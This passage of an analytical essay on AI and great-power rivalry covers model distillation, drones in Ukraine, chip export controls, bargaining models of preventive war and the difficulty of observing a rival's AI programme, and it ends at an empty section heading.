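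Developers can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation spares the follower much of the research needed to develop those abilities. But it works only on models the follower can query, so a government that kept its best system secret would be harder to imitate this way.

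Traditional espionage also continues. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while working with Chinese technology firms. As with the stealth blueprints, the recipient of such files still has to make the chips and get thousands of them to work together. Neither case shows how much of China's progress comes from copying and how much from its own research. A rival that obtained a model by any of these routes would also have to integrate it into its weapons and headquarters, and would face its own bottlenecks in doing so.

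### Measure and countermeasure in Ukraine

A state that cannot copy a weapon may still be able to defeat it. The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016) argued that rifle shots and off-the-shelf software were enough to stop the drones of the time, and that the spread of drones was therefore unlikely to have a lasting effect on international stability. In an interview with Gady, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (2019), Mauro Gilli said the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded away.

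The war in Ukraine supports the point about countermeasures but not the conclusion drawn from it. Jamming is so effective that only about 10 to 20 per cent of drones without AI navigation reach their targets, according to a March 2025 study that Steckler cites. Armies still use them because they can tolerate losing most of them. By October 2025 Ukraine was deploying about 9,000 drones a day.

The same study found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets to around 70 to 80 per cent, though the strikes remained imprecise. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300. If a drone costs $1,000 and 15 per cent get through, each drone that reaches its target costs about $6,700. With the module and 75 per cent getting through, that falls to about $1,700. If only one side had this technology, it would get roughly four times as many drones to their targets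 for the same money.

Neither side has been able to keep such an advantage to itself. Investigators have found the same Nvidia processors in Russian and Ukrainian drones, and Russia obtains them through grey markets. Both armies also get around jamming without AI, by steering drones through a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind them. Russia gained an early lead in these drones because senior Ukrainians thought the cables too low-tech, but pressure from the front forced them to change their minds. Before 2022 Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and it can now do so in as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that they simply stop using a new device if it fails.

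At that speed, a single device is unlikely to provide a lasting lead. Drones can still have a large effect, since both armies can become deadlier while the gap between them stays the same. Ukraine is also weak evidence about fully autonomous weapons, because nearly all of its drones still need pilots. The country trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, the company that makes the $300 module, called the state of drone swarming "overstated".

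### Do drones help the weaker side?

Ukraine's survival against a much larger army suggests that drones and AI can narrow the gap between stronger and weaker militaries. Steckler calls the technology an equaliser there, and a Ukrainian soldier told him that his unit was still standing only because of its drone pilots. Scharre (2026) extends the argument to the war with Iran, which he describes as America's first taste of a new era. The United States led the world in stealth and precision weapons for decades, but he expects it to have no comparable lead in drones and AI, because small states and even armed groups can afford some versions of them.

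The same war also supports the opposite view. Ukraine can deploy 9,000 drones a day because it makes hundreds of thousands a month, and one of the war's main lessons, according to Steckler, is that scale decides the outcome when the two sides are closely matched. This favours China, whose companies make over 80 per cent of the world's commercial drones. Even Ukraine, after years of trying, cannot do without Chinese parts. A weaker state that depends on another country's factories can rely on drones to narrow the gap only as long as that country is willing to sell.

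Both views can be right because they concern different kinds of conflict. A weaker state may only need to inflict enough losses to make an attacker give up an invasion or a bombing campaign, and cheap drones help with that. Drones would therefore tend to narrow the gap between the United States and a country such as Iran. In a long war between two industrial powers that copy each other's designs within months, neither would keep an advantage in quality, and the one with more factories would probably become stronger.

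### Export controls and the fear of being shut out

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to preserve its lead in AI by restricting sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines needed to make them. These controls matter even if a rival copies the best models, because a state with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of the same model to plan operations, search for flaws in software or do research on the next model.

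The evidence on how well US controls on chip exports work is mixed. DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the first version of the rules and that Washington later banned too. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The controls seem to have made Chinese developers' work harder without stopping it, but nobody can observe how far they would have got with unlimited chips.

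The controls are less useful against drones. The processors in a drone are small enough to smuggle in large numbers, as Russia's supply shows. Flight control and communications rely mostly on older, simpler chips, and Steckler reports that China is on course to control the world market for those.

Denial might also provoke the state it is meant to hold back. The usual example is Japan in 1941. In July, Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and the United States, Britain and the Dutch government in exile froze Japan's assets. In practice this cut off Japan's oil, about four-fifths of which had come from the United States. Its reserves would last perhaps two years, and an American shipbuilding programme would soon leave its navy far behind. Japan's leaders doubted they could win a long war, but they expected to be weaker with every month they waited. In December, Japan attacked Pearl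 Harbor and set out to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

China's position differs from Japan's in several ways. Oil is gone once a navy burns it, so the embargo made Japan weaker each month. Chips that China already owns keep working, so the controls slow its growth without reducing the power it has. Japan could also hope to capture the oil it lacked. The most advanced chip factories are in Taiwan, and an invader could not easily run them without foreign machines, spare parts and the engineers' unwritten knowledge. But an invasion that wrecked them would also deprive the United States of their chips. Finally, the embargo came four years into Japan's war in China, when Washington was demanding that Japan withdraw, so it's hard to separate the effect of that demand from the effect of losing the oil.

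The Cold War is a less alarming precedent. Western governments jointly restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc for four decades from 1949, and the Soviet Union evaded the rules rather than going to war over them. Gilli and Gilli describe how Soviet spies learned how to make the quiet propellers of American submarines, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. In the early 1980s Moscow illegally bought suitable machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company. China's response so far has been closer to the Soviet Union's than to Japan's. It has invested heavily in making its own chips and has restricted exports of rare earths, on which American weapons makers depend.

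### What would spread and what could last

An advantage is likely to disappear soonest if an enemy can observe it in use and copy it with commercial parts, as with a cheap attack drone or a new way to get around jamming. The abilities of publicly available AI models also spread quickly. A state might keep a secret model to itself for longer, but it could not be sure how long, because it might not notice if the model were stolen.

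Advantages that a state has to accumulate should last longer. They include large stocks of advanced chips, factories that can make millions of drones, forces that have practised using them, and the experience needed to build stealth aircraft or submarines. The United States and its allies dominate advanced chips while China dominates drone manufacturing, so these advantages might partly offset each other. Countries with neither the chips nor the factories could face a longer-lasting gap. They can buy drones and license models, but a supplier could cut them off in a crisis.

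Even rapid copying may not close the gap if AI progress speeds up enough, because the same delay would then leave the copying state further behind. Cheap drones have so far spread fast enough to make any lead in them short-lived, but there is no comparable experience with a military advantage built on advanced AI.

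## Why an expected gap gives a rival reason to attack early

A government that expects a rival to pull ahead in AI weapons can wait and accept worse terms later, or use force while its chances are still reasonable. Fearon explains why the two states may be unable to make a deal instead, even if they agree about who is stronger, understand each other's aims and would rather avoid war.

### A promise that nobody can enforce

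Suppose two states have 100 dollars to divide every year, and one is growing stronger. At present the rising state has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war. The winner would take all the money from then on, but damage from the war would cost each side 10 dollars a year. Fighting now is therefore worth an average of 30 dollars a year to the rising state and 50 to the declining one. Both would do better with an agreement that gave the rising state 40 dollars a year and the declining state 60.

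Now suppose the rising state is about to field a weapon that will raise its chance of winning to 90 per cent. From next year it could expect 80 dollars a year from a war, so it would have no reason to keep accepting 40. It could promise now to stick to the agreement, and might mean it, since the promise could save it from an attack. But no court or police force can make a government keep its word. The declining state can foresee this, and may decide to fight before its odds worsen.

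Fearon illustrates the problem with Russia before 1914. Austria-Hungary and Germany feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and break up the Austrian empire. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint, because that would have made an attack less likely. But once Russia had grown stronger, Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive policy, so the promise was hardly worth making. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk a war, but he doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

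A rising state may avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength. When European powers gained territory, they sometimes let their rivals take some too, and Fearon suggests that this "compensation" reduced the incentive for preventive war. A state ahead in AI could in principle share chips or access to its models for the same reason.

### How large and how sudden the shift must be

Powell works out when a shift in power is too large for any deal to prevent war. In a simple version of his model, *p*₁ is the rising state's chance of winning now and *p*₂ is its chance from next year on. War costs the declining state *cD* and the rising state *cR* each year, as shares of the money they divide that year. Both governments value the future less than the present, so a dollar next year is worth only *d* dollars today. If *d* is 0.9, 100 dollars every year for ever is worth 1,000 dollars now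 (100 divided by 1 − 0.9).

If the declining state fights now, it can expect a share of 1 − *p*₁ − *cD* every year, which is worth (1 − *p*₁ − *cD*) / (1 − *d*) in total. If it waits, the most the rising state can offer it this year is everything. From next year, however, the rising state will insist on at least *p*₂ − *cR* a year, because it could get that much by fighting. That leaves at most 1 − *p*₂ + *cR* a year for the declining state, so waiting is worth no more than 1 + *d* × (1 − *p*₂ + *cR*) / (1 − *d*). Multiplying both totals by 1 − *d* and rearranging shows that the declining state does better to fight if

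*d* × *p*₂ − *p*₁ > *cD* + *d* × *cR*

The left side measures the power shift, with next year's odds given slightly less weight than today's. The right side is the cost of war to both states. The table applies the formula to the example above, in which *p*₁ is 0.4, *d* is 0.9 and both costs are 0.1.

| Rising state's chance of winning from next year | Power shift | Cost of war | Value of fighting now | Most that waiting could be worth |
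|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.41 | 0.19 | $500 | $280 |
| 60 per cent | 0.14 | 0.19 | $500 | $550 |

If the rising state's chance is going to exceed about 66 per cent, for example by reaching 90 per cent, the declining state will fight even if its rival offers it the whole 100 dollars this year. If the chance will stay below that level, for example at 60 per cent, a generous enough offer can keep the peace.

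The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning still goes from 40 to 90 per cent, but by five points a year over ten years. In the first year the left side of the inequality is only 0.005 (0.9 × 0.45 − 0.4), far below 0.19, and it shrinks after that. The declining state ends up just as weak, but every year its rival could offer it at least as much as it would gain by fighting.

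Slow adoption of AI weapons should therefore reduce the danger, even if the gap eventually becomes very large. The danger should also be lower if AI mainly helps a state by making its economy grow, because growth very rarely shifts power fast enough to give a rival reason to attack early, as Monteiro and Debs note in *An Economic Theory of War* (2018). Advanced AI could be an exception if it produced explosive growth. It could also shift power suddenly without any growth, for example by finding a way into a rival's military networks.

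### What a war would cost

The result depends heavily on how long the damage from a war lasts. In Fearon's version of the model, each side suffers the damage only once, and the rising state dictates terms as soon as it is stronger, so even a small shift in power can lead to war. With the same starting odds and the same value of *d*, the declining state would fight to prevent a rise in its rival's chance of winning from 40 to 46 per cent, even if the war did it damage equal to a full year's stake.

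Powell assumes instead that war permanently destroys a share of whatever the states are dividing. If it destroys a fifth, governments that care greatly about the future will fight only to prevent a shift of more than 25 percentage points. If it destroys half, no shift is large enough to make them fight. Fearon's assumption seems to fit a short bombing campaign better, and Powell's a long war between industrial powers.

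Nuclear war would cause far greater losses than either. If *cD* is 1, the declining state loses as much each year as everything it was bargaining over. The left side of the inequality can never exceed *d*, which is less than 1, so no power shift would be large enough to make the state attack. A government would start such a war only if it valued its survival more than everything it was bargaining over and expected a stronger rival to destroy it.

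Governments may also gamble that a war will stay conventional. Suppose each side loses 0.1 a year from a conventional war and 1 a year from a nuclear one. If the rising state's chance of winning is about to go from 40 to 90 per cent, the declining state would still do better to attack when the risk of nuclear war is 10 per cent, but not when it is 20 per cent. A modest error in judging that risk could therefore determine whether there is a war.

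A government might also make a limited attack to delay its rival. Before the shift in the example, any deal that both sides prefer to war gives the declining state at least 50 dollars a year, and afterwards it can get at most 20. Each year of delay is worth at least 30 dollars to it, so an attack that delayed its rival by two years might be worthwhile if it cost less than about 60 dollars. But when the delay ends, the declining state faces the same choice again.

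### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

No state is known to have gone to war to stop a rival's AI programme. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, because those programmes can also change the balance of power quickly. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps gathered the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found this more likely if the two states had fought before, if their foreign policies were very different and if the state building the bomb was highly autocratic. Governments seem to have worried about who was getting the bomb as well as the bomb itself. But the cases are few, and researchers can easily miss plans that a government considered in secret and then dropped.

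Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 shows how hard it is to tell whether an attack worked. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor within minutes and all returned home. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), argues from Iraqi sources that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme. Iraq had to take a slower technical route, yet within a decade it was close to being able to build a bomb. Israel did better in 2007, when it bombed a reactor in Syria. Syria did not retaliate, and there is no sign that it rebuilt the reactor.

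In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and scientists, and the United States then bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. The Pentagon later said the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by up to two years, although an early American intelligence assessment had put the delay at a few months. International inspectors could no longer verify where more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was. The attacks had delayed the programme without removing the attackers' reasons for attacking, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in 2026. Arquilla considers the 2026 air campaign a strategic failure.

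The United States, by contrast, chose not to attack the Soviet Union. The United States was the only nuclear power until August 1949, and some Americans argued for attacking before the Soviet Union could build a large arsenal. NSC-68, a secret policy paper written for President Truman in April 1950, rejected the idea. It said that atomic bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also said that most Americans would find an unprovoked attack unacceptable.

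American officials considered an early attack again when China was close to getting the bomb. In July 1963 the American envoy Averell Harriman sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, which would probably gain only a few years. President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike that September, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

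In terms of the inequality, American officials expected a high cost of war with the Soviet Union and a small power shift from a Chinese bomb. These decisions may be a better guide to rivalry over AI than the raids on Iraq, Syria and Iran, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and those three countries had none. But officials in 1964 had almost two decades of experience with nuclear weapons when they estimated the effect of a Chinese bomb, and nobody has comparable experience with advanced AI.

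### Which state would attack over AI?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to advanced AI. RAND's final version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, sets out the framework's four variables: the kind of power shift that leaders expect, how well different preventive measures would work, how much a state would lose by taking them, and whether leaders think that war with the rival, or excessive demands from it, are inevitable.

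The inequality includes the shift and the cost of war, but not the chance that an attack fails to stop the programme or the differences between rivals. In the model, a stronger state always uses its strength to demand more, but governments trust some states not to. The United States, for example, did not consider bombing Britain's nuclear programme.

Burdette and Demelash find that the risk is greatest if leaders expect advanced AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be quick and the first state to keep its lead. The researchers still judge war unlikely in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent a rival from getting one, so the leading state may be the more dangerous one.

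The size of the power shift does not explain this difference very well. If two states are evenly matched and one expects the other's chance of winning to rise to 90 per cent, the left side of the inequality is 0.31 with *d* at 0.9. If instead one state has a monopoly, and its rival's chance of winning will rise from 10 to 50 per cent if the rival catches up, the left side is only slightly higher, at 0.35. How each attack would go probably matters more. A state with advanced AI could use it to plan the attack and limit retaliation. It would also already know what the technology could do, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to go to war based on a forecast.

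*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also starts from Fearon's theory but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It argues that there is a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems. People who accept the theory can still disagree about the risk, because it depends on what states believe. A state has a strong reason to attack if it expects its rival to become unbeatable within a year and thinks it can fight without suffering nuclear retaliation. If it doubts either, that reason is much weaker.

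In some models, pressure towards hostility arises without any such extreme assumptions. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the American-Chinese race as a series of games. In the simplest, both countries' economies grow fastest if they cooperate, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other, so both do. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. The model shows how rational governments could end up in a position that neither wanted. But its results depend on the payoffs that the modeller gives each side, so we cannot use it to estimate how likely war is.

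### What leaders would have to believe

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concludes from the RAND study that war over AI probably depends on whether leaders become convinced that the technology is powerful. This is awkward for Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and for anyone else who advises governments on AI, because an accurate warning about what the technology might do could make a preventive attack more likely.

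Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think disbelief in superintelligence offers some protection against an early attack for now. Because superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. Unlike the missiles in Cuba, which were visibly weapons, a data centre could just as easily be designing medicines.

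This protection may not last. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but repeating a slogan is very different from deciding to risk war. Stronger evidence of rapid progress could make governments more willing to take that risk. METR has already found that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Rendall and colleagues expect the danger to be particularly high if a rival's systems were clearly improving themselves at an accelerating rate. A government might then risk nuclear war to keep its rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as they say the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike, and the two sides reached a deal, so the crisis is better evidence that leaders will accept a high risk of war than that they will attack.

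Chinese leaders may not see the threat in the same way as American ones. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, expects China to follow American AI projects closely and to get past their security with little trouble. It also says that more of the influential people in China seem to doubt that large language models can lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, Chinese leaders might stay calm for longer and then become alarmed suddenly, with less time left to negotiate.

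In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Knowing more about each other's progress would help prevent wars that begin because both sides think they can win. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why AI could cause such wars. Governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, tests of those capabilities are often inaccurate, and a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks.

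Openness would do much less to solve a commitment problem. The declining state in the example attacks because it knows exactly how strong its rival will be next year. Powell makes a similar point about the 1930s. At first the British government did not know how much Hitler wanted, and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. As it learned more, it became surer that it would rather fight him than accommodate him. Inspecting a rival's AI could prevent a war if inspectors found it weaker than expected, but could also lead to war if they found that it was about to become overwhelming.

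### Whether an attack could stop a rival's programme

A government that fears falling behind would still need a workable plan of attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably not be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. A nuclear programme has recognisable stages, such as enriching uranium to the level a bomb needs, but an AI company might release a stronger model every few months, and none of them may stand out as decisive.

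Governments could therefore wait too long to attack, which would be good for peace. But the lack of a clear threshold might also make them act early. A leader who expected no better warning later might treat an ordinary advance as the last chance to strike. This seems less likely if an attack would be both dangerous and ineffective, but a leader might be more tempted by a cyberattack that seemed able to eliminate the programme quietly. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to do this.

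The RAND study suggests making an attack harder by spreading AI development over many protected data centres, with spare capacity in case some are lost. In the example above, an attack that delayed the rising state by two years was worth at least 60 dollars, but it would be worth as little as 7.50 if that state could recover in three months. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and improving defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces. They argue that the United States should aim first to avoid disaster on the way to advanced AI, whatever course the technology takes. However, a state that no longer fears an attack on its data centres can develop AI with less risk, which may alarm its rivals.

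Fearon, writing in the same collection as Kreps, gives a more basic reason to expect restraint. He thinks advanced AI will not let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike or defend perfectly against them. If he is right, a country that fell far behind in AI could still deter an invasion, so states would have less reason to start a war to avoid falling behind. But leaders would have to believe this, and Karl Mueller points out in another chapter that fear of a disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

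### Taiwan's chip plants

China might be able to slow American AI without attacking the United States. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims Taiwan as its territory. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into a war. They don't suggest that chips would be the only cause, since the dispute is much older than the AI industry.

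A blockade or an attack that stopped the chip plants would hurt both countries, but American companies might lose more because American export controls already keep many of the best chips out of China. If an American company had expected to double its stock of chips every year, two years without new supplies would leave it with only a quarter of the chips it had planned for. A Chinese government that feared a sudden American lead could use a blockade or an attack to delay it.

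It would also be very risky. American forces might come to Taiwan's defence, and the fighting could spread to American or Chinese territory, with both countries armed with nuclear weapons. American companies would keep the chips they already had, which might be enough if they were close to a breakthrough. The United States is also expanding its chip production, including at the Taiwanese company TSMC's plants in Arizona. As that capacity grows, stopping production in Taiwan would delay American AI less. China might then have less reason to attack, but it could also see the years before the new plants are ready as its best opportunity.

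The plants could also make a peaceful settlement harder because they are a source of future power. Fearon compares this kind of problem to the Soviet Union's demand for some small Finnish islands in 1939. Finland refused partly because it thought Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Fearon later found that states can avoid such wars if they can make concessions that are each too small to change the military balance much. Powell adds that a small jump in the balance need not cause a war either. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a concession would have to change the chance of victory by at least 25 percentage points to make fighting certain.

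Control of Taiwan's most advanced chip plants would be hard to hand over in small steps, although nobody knows whether it would greatly change the odds of a war. China would gain most if it acquired the plants intact, which an invasion would make unlikely. If American leaders believed that chips would decide the balance of power, they might therefore resist a peaceful union between Taiwan and China almost as strongly as an invasion.

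## Secret programmes and threats to sabotage them

In Powell's model, the rising state grows stronger whatever it does, and its rival can foresee this. In practice, a government chooses whether to build a weapon, and it often hides the work. Debs and Monteiro modelled that choice and found that the threat of attack can keep the peace if rivals can see each other's programmes. If programmes are easy to hide, some states arm in secret, and rivals sometimes attack states that are not arming.

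### A weapon that a state can hide

The model has two states, a builder and an observer, which divide 100 dollars in each of two years. The builder first decides whether to pay for a weapon that would be ready in the second year. The observer can't see this decision directly, but if the builder is arming, the observer has a fixed probability of finding evidence of it. It never finds evidence when the builder is not arming. The observer then either attacks, which destroys any programme, or offers the builder a share of the first year's money. In the second year it makes another offer, which has to be more generous if the builder has the weapon.

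Suppose, as in the earlier example, that fighting now is worth 30 dollars to the builder and 50 to the observer. In peacetime the observer offers the builder 30 dollars, the least it will accept, and keeps 70. With the weapon, the builder could demand 80 dollars in the second year, 50 more than before. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, the weapon is worth 45 dollars to the builder, and the observer would lose the same amount. Developing the weapon costs 9 dollars.

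If the observer attacks, it gets 50 dollars this year rather than 70. It will pay that 20 dollars to prevent a loss of 45, provided it is sure the builder is arming. The builder gets 30 dollars whether it fights or accepts the offer, so an attack costs it only the 9 dollars it spent on the weapon.

If the observer can see everything, there is no war. The builder knows that arming would bring an attack and waste 9 dollars, so it doesn't arm. The observer sees that there is no weapon, so it has no reason to attack. In Powell's model the same shift in power led to war because the rising state could not choose to stay weak. Transparency therefore helps most when a state can choose not to build the weapon, and much less when its new strength comes from something it would pursue anyway, such as economic growth.

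Detection doesn't have to be perfect. Let *g* be the value of the weapon (45 dollars), *k* its cost (9), *c* the cost of an attack to the observer (20) and *s* the chance that the observer detects a programme. If the observer attacks only when it has evidence, a builder that arms will get away with it with probability 1 − *s*. Arming is not worth the money if

(1 − *s*) × *g* ≤ *k*

With these numbers, an 80 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter the builder.

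If the chance of detection is only 50 per cent, neither state can safely be predictable. If the observer never attacked without evidence, the builder would be tempted to arm, since an even chance of gaining 45 dollars is well worth spending 9. But if the builder always armed, the observer would always attack, and the builder would waste its money. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its behaviour, the builder arms with probability 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *g*/*c*), which is 62 per cent. An observer that sees no evidence attacks with probability 1 − *k* / ((1 − *s*) × *g*), which is 60 per cent.

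In 1,000 such rivalries, about 615 builders would arm, and observers would catch and attack half of them. In the other 692 rivalries, the observer would see nothing but would still attack in 415, including 231 where the builder had no programme. Almost a third of all attacks would therefore be mistaken. The table shows how the results change with the chance of detection.

| Chance of detecting a programme | Builder arms | Observer attacks after seeing nothing | Overall chance of attack | Share of attacks that are mistaken |
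|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 44% | 80% | 80% | 56% |
| 50 per cent | 62% | 60% | 72% | 32% |
| 70 per cent | 73% | 33% | 67% | 14% |
| 80 per cent or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | none |

Better detection reduces both attacks and mistakes, but it also makes arming more common until the chance of detection reaches 80 per cent, when arming suddenly drops to zero. When a good intelligence service finds nothing, the observer is more reassured, so the builder can arm more often before the observer becomes suspicious enough to attack. The percentages depend on invented payoffs and are not forecasts. The sudden drop would also be less clear-cut in reality, because neither state would know the chance of detection.

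### Why better attacks lead to more mistakes

An observer that sees no sign of a programme will attack if it thinks the chance of a hidden one is above *c*/*g*, which is 44 per cent in the example. If an attack cost only 10 dollars, the threshold would fall to 22 per cent. Builders would be more cautious, arming 36 per cent of the time instead of 62. The overall chance of attack would fall slightly, from 72 to 67 per cent, but 57 per cent of attacks would now hit a state that was not arming.

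Debs and Monteiro also analyse a version of their model that continues indefinitely, in which an attack sets the programme back by a certain number of years. The longer the delay, the less the attack costs per year. An attack that costs 20 dollars works out at about 10.50 dollars a year if the delay lasts two years, but about 3 dollars a year if it lasts ten. States arm less often when they expect attacks to cause long delays. Their rivals still attack on suspicion, so a larger share of the attacks are mistaken.

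In the longer version, the observer can also offer the builder more than 30 dollars a year not to arm. This sometimes works, but an attack would disarm the builder without any payments, so an attack becomes more attractive as the amount the observer has to pay rises.

### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American invasion of Iraq. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade, although the State Department's analysts disagreed. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

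The model helps to explain why weak evidence could be enough to justify an attack. The lack of firm proof did little to reassure Washington, because inspectors had found a much larger programme after the 1991 Gulf War than Western intelligence had suspected. American officials expected a quick and fairly cheap victory. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they also came to see a hostile state getting the bomb as far more harmful. In the model's terms, *c* was low and *g* was high, so a little suspicion was enough to justify an attack. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that Vice-President Dick Cheney wanted to treat even a one per cent chance of al-Qaeda getting a nuclear weapon as a certainty. That threshold makes sense in the model only if the weapon would do a hundred times as much harm as the attack.

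The case doesn't fit the model fully. In the model, a state that is not arming never produces evidence that it is. But in 2002, officials cited aluminium tubes that Iraq had bought for rockets, and documents about uranium from Niger that turned out to be forgeries. Inspectors had also returned to Iraq four months before the war and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. If fear of a hidden programme had been the only motive, their reports should have made an attack less likely. The case therefore gives more support to the claim that a powerful state will attack on ambiguous evidence than to the claim that uncertainty alone caused the war. The war also cost far more than its planners expected, so their estimate of *c* was too low.

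### When suspicion becomes an attack

A weapons programme takes years, so the observer must decide when to act as well as whether to. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a programme with two stages. The observer has little objection to the first stage but would attack if it knew the programme had reached the second. It receives only occasional intelligence about which stage the programme is in.

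Suppose the builder has a 20 per cent chance each year of completing its current stage. If a year passes in which the observer learns nothing new and no bomb appears, it should put the chance that the programme has reached the second stage at 17 per cent. After five such years the chance is 50 per cent, and after ten it is 67 per cent. An observer that attacked at 50 per cent would wait five years, and half of its attacks would be mistaken. But if it learned in the fourth year that the programme was still in the first stage, its estimate would fall to zero and it would start waiting again. Crises can therefore build up and fade without any change in either government's aims.

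The observer waits less if the weapon would shift power more or if it would lose less by attacking. It also generally attacks sooner if the second stage is faster, because each further year of waiting is riskier. Bas and Coe find that a builder able to finish quickly may therefore be less likely to get the weapon. Better monitoring makes mistaken wars less likely, but in some conditions it makes proliferation more likely, because an observer that finds a programme still in its first stage gives the builder more time.

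The historical record broadly supports the link between intelligence estimates and attacks. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports Bas and Coe's finding that preventive attacks occurred in about 6 per cent of cases in which a nuclear programme seemed less than four years from success, compared with 1.9 per cent when success seemed further off. Governments were also more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed close. These percentages rest on a handful of attacks, and Bas and Coe had to rely on American intelligence estimates even when the likely attacker was another country, such as Israel. In their data, most programmes that seemed close to success did not provoke an attack.

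### Why AI programmes are hard to observe

A state monitoring a rival's AI programme would probably have less evidence than one monitoring a nuclear programme. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and seismometers can detect an underground nuclear test. An AI model is a file that can run on thousands of computers or sit unused on one. Its developer can test it inside a data centre, where the test looks like any other computing job. The same data centre may run a public chatbot at one time and military planning software at another.

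The physical side of AI development is easier to see. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and give off heat, and governments can try to track purchases of advanced chips. But Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable guides to progress, because better algorithms, model designs and training data may matter as much. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. DeepSeek had used much less hardware than American companies used for comparable models, so counting its chips would have been misleading.

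Counting chips could also cause a false alarm. In one of Arnold's examples, American agencies notice that China is stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing towards superintelligence, when it is in fact preparing a national cloud-computing service. Agencies that count chips could instead miss a new model design because it needs no unusual hardware.

Spies might learn more than satellites, but they would have to cover at least a dozen American laboratories that develop frontier models, some of them at several sites. Arnold thinks China can spy more easily than the United States, because American companies guard their secrets poorly and Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate. Anyone can download many of the Chinese models, which gives American analysts some information, but only about what the companies choose to publish. Spying can itself raise tension, because an agent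 who reports on a rival's progress can also steal the research.

In Debs and Monteiro's model, any evidence of arming is genuine. If innocent civilian projects sometimes caused false alarms by looking like weapons work, the threat of attack could not deter arming completely unless the observer could check each alarm or was committed to acting on it. An observer that believed the threat had stopped the builder from arming would dismiss every alarm as false. The builder could then arm without much risk, so the observer could not safely ignore the alarms.

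### Why both sides may overrate their chances

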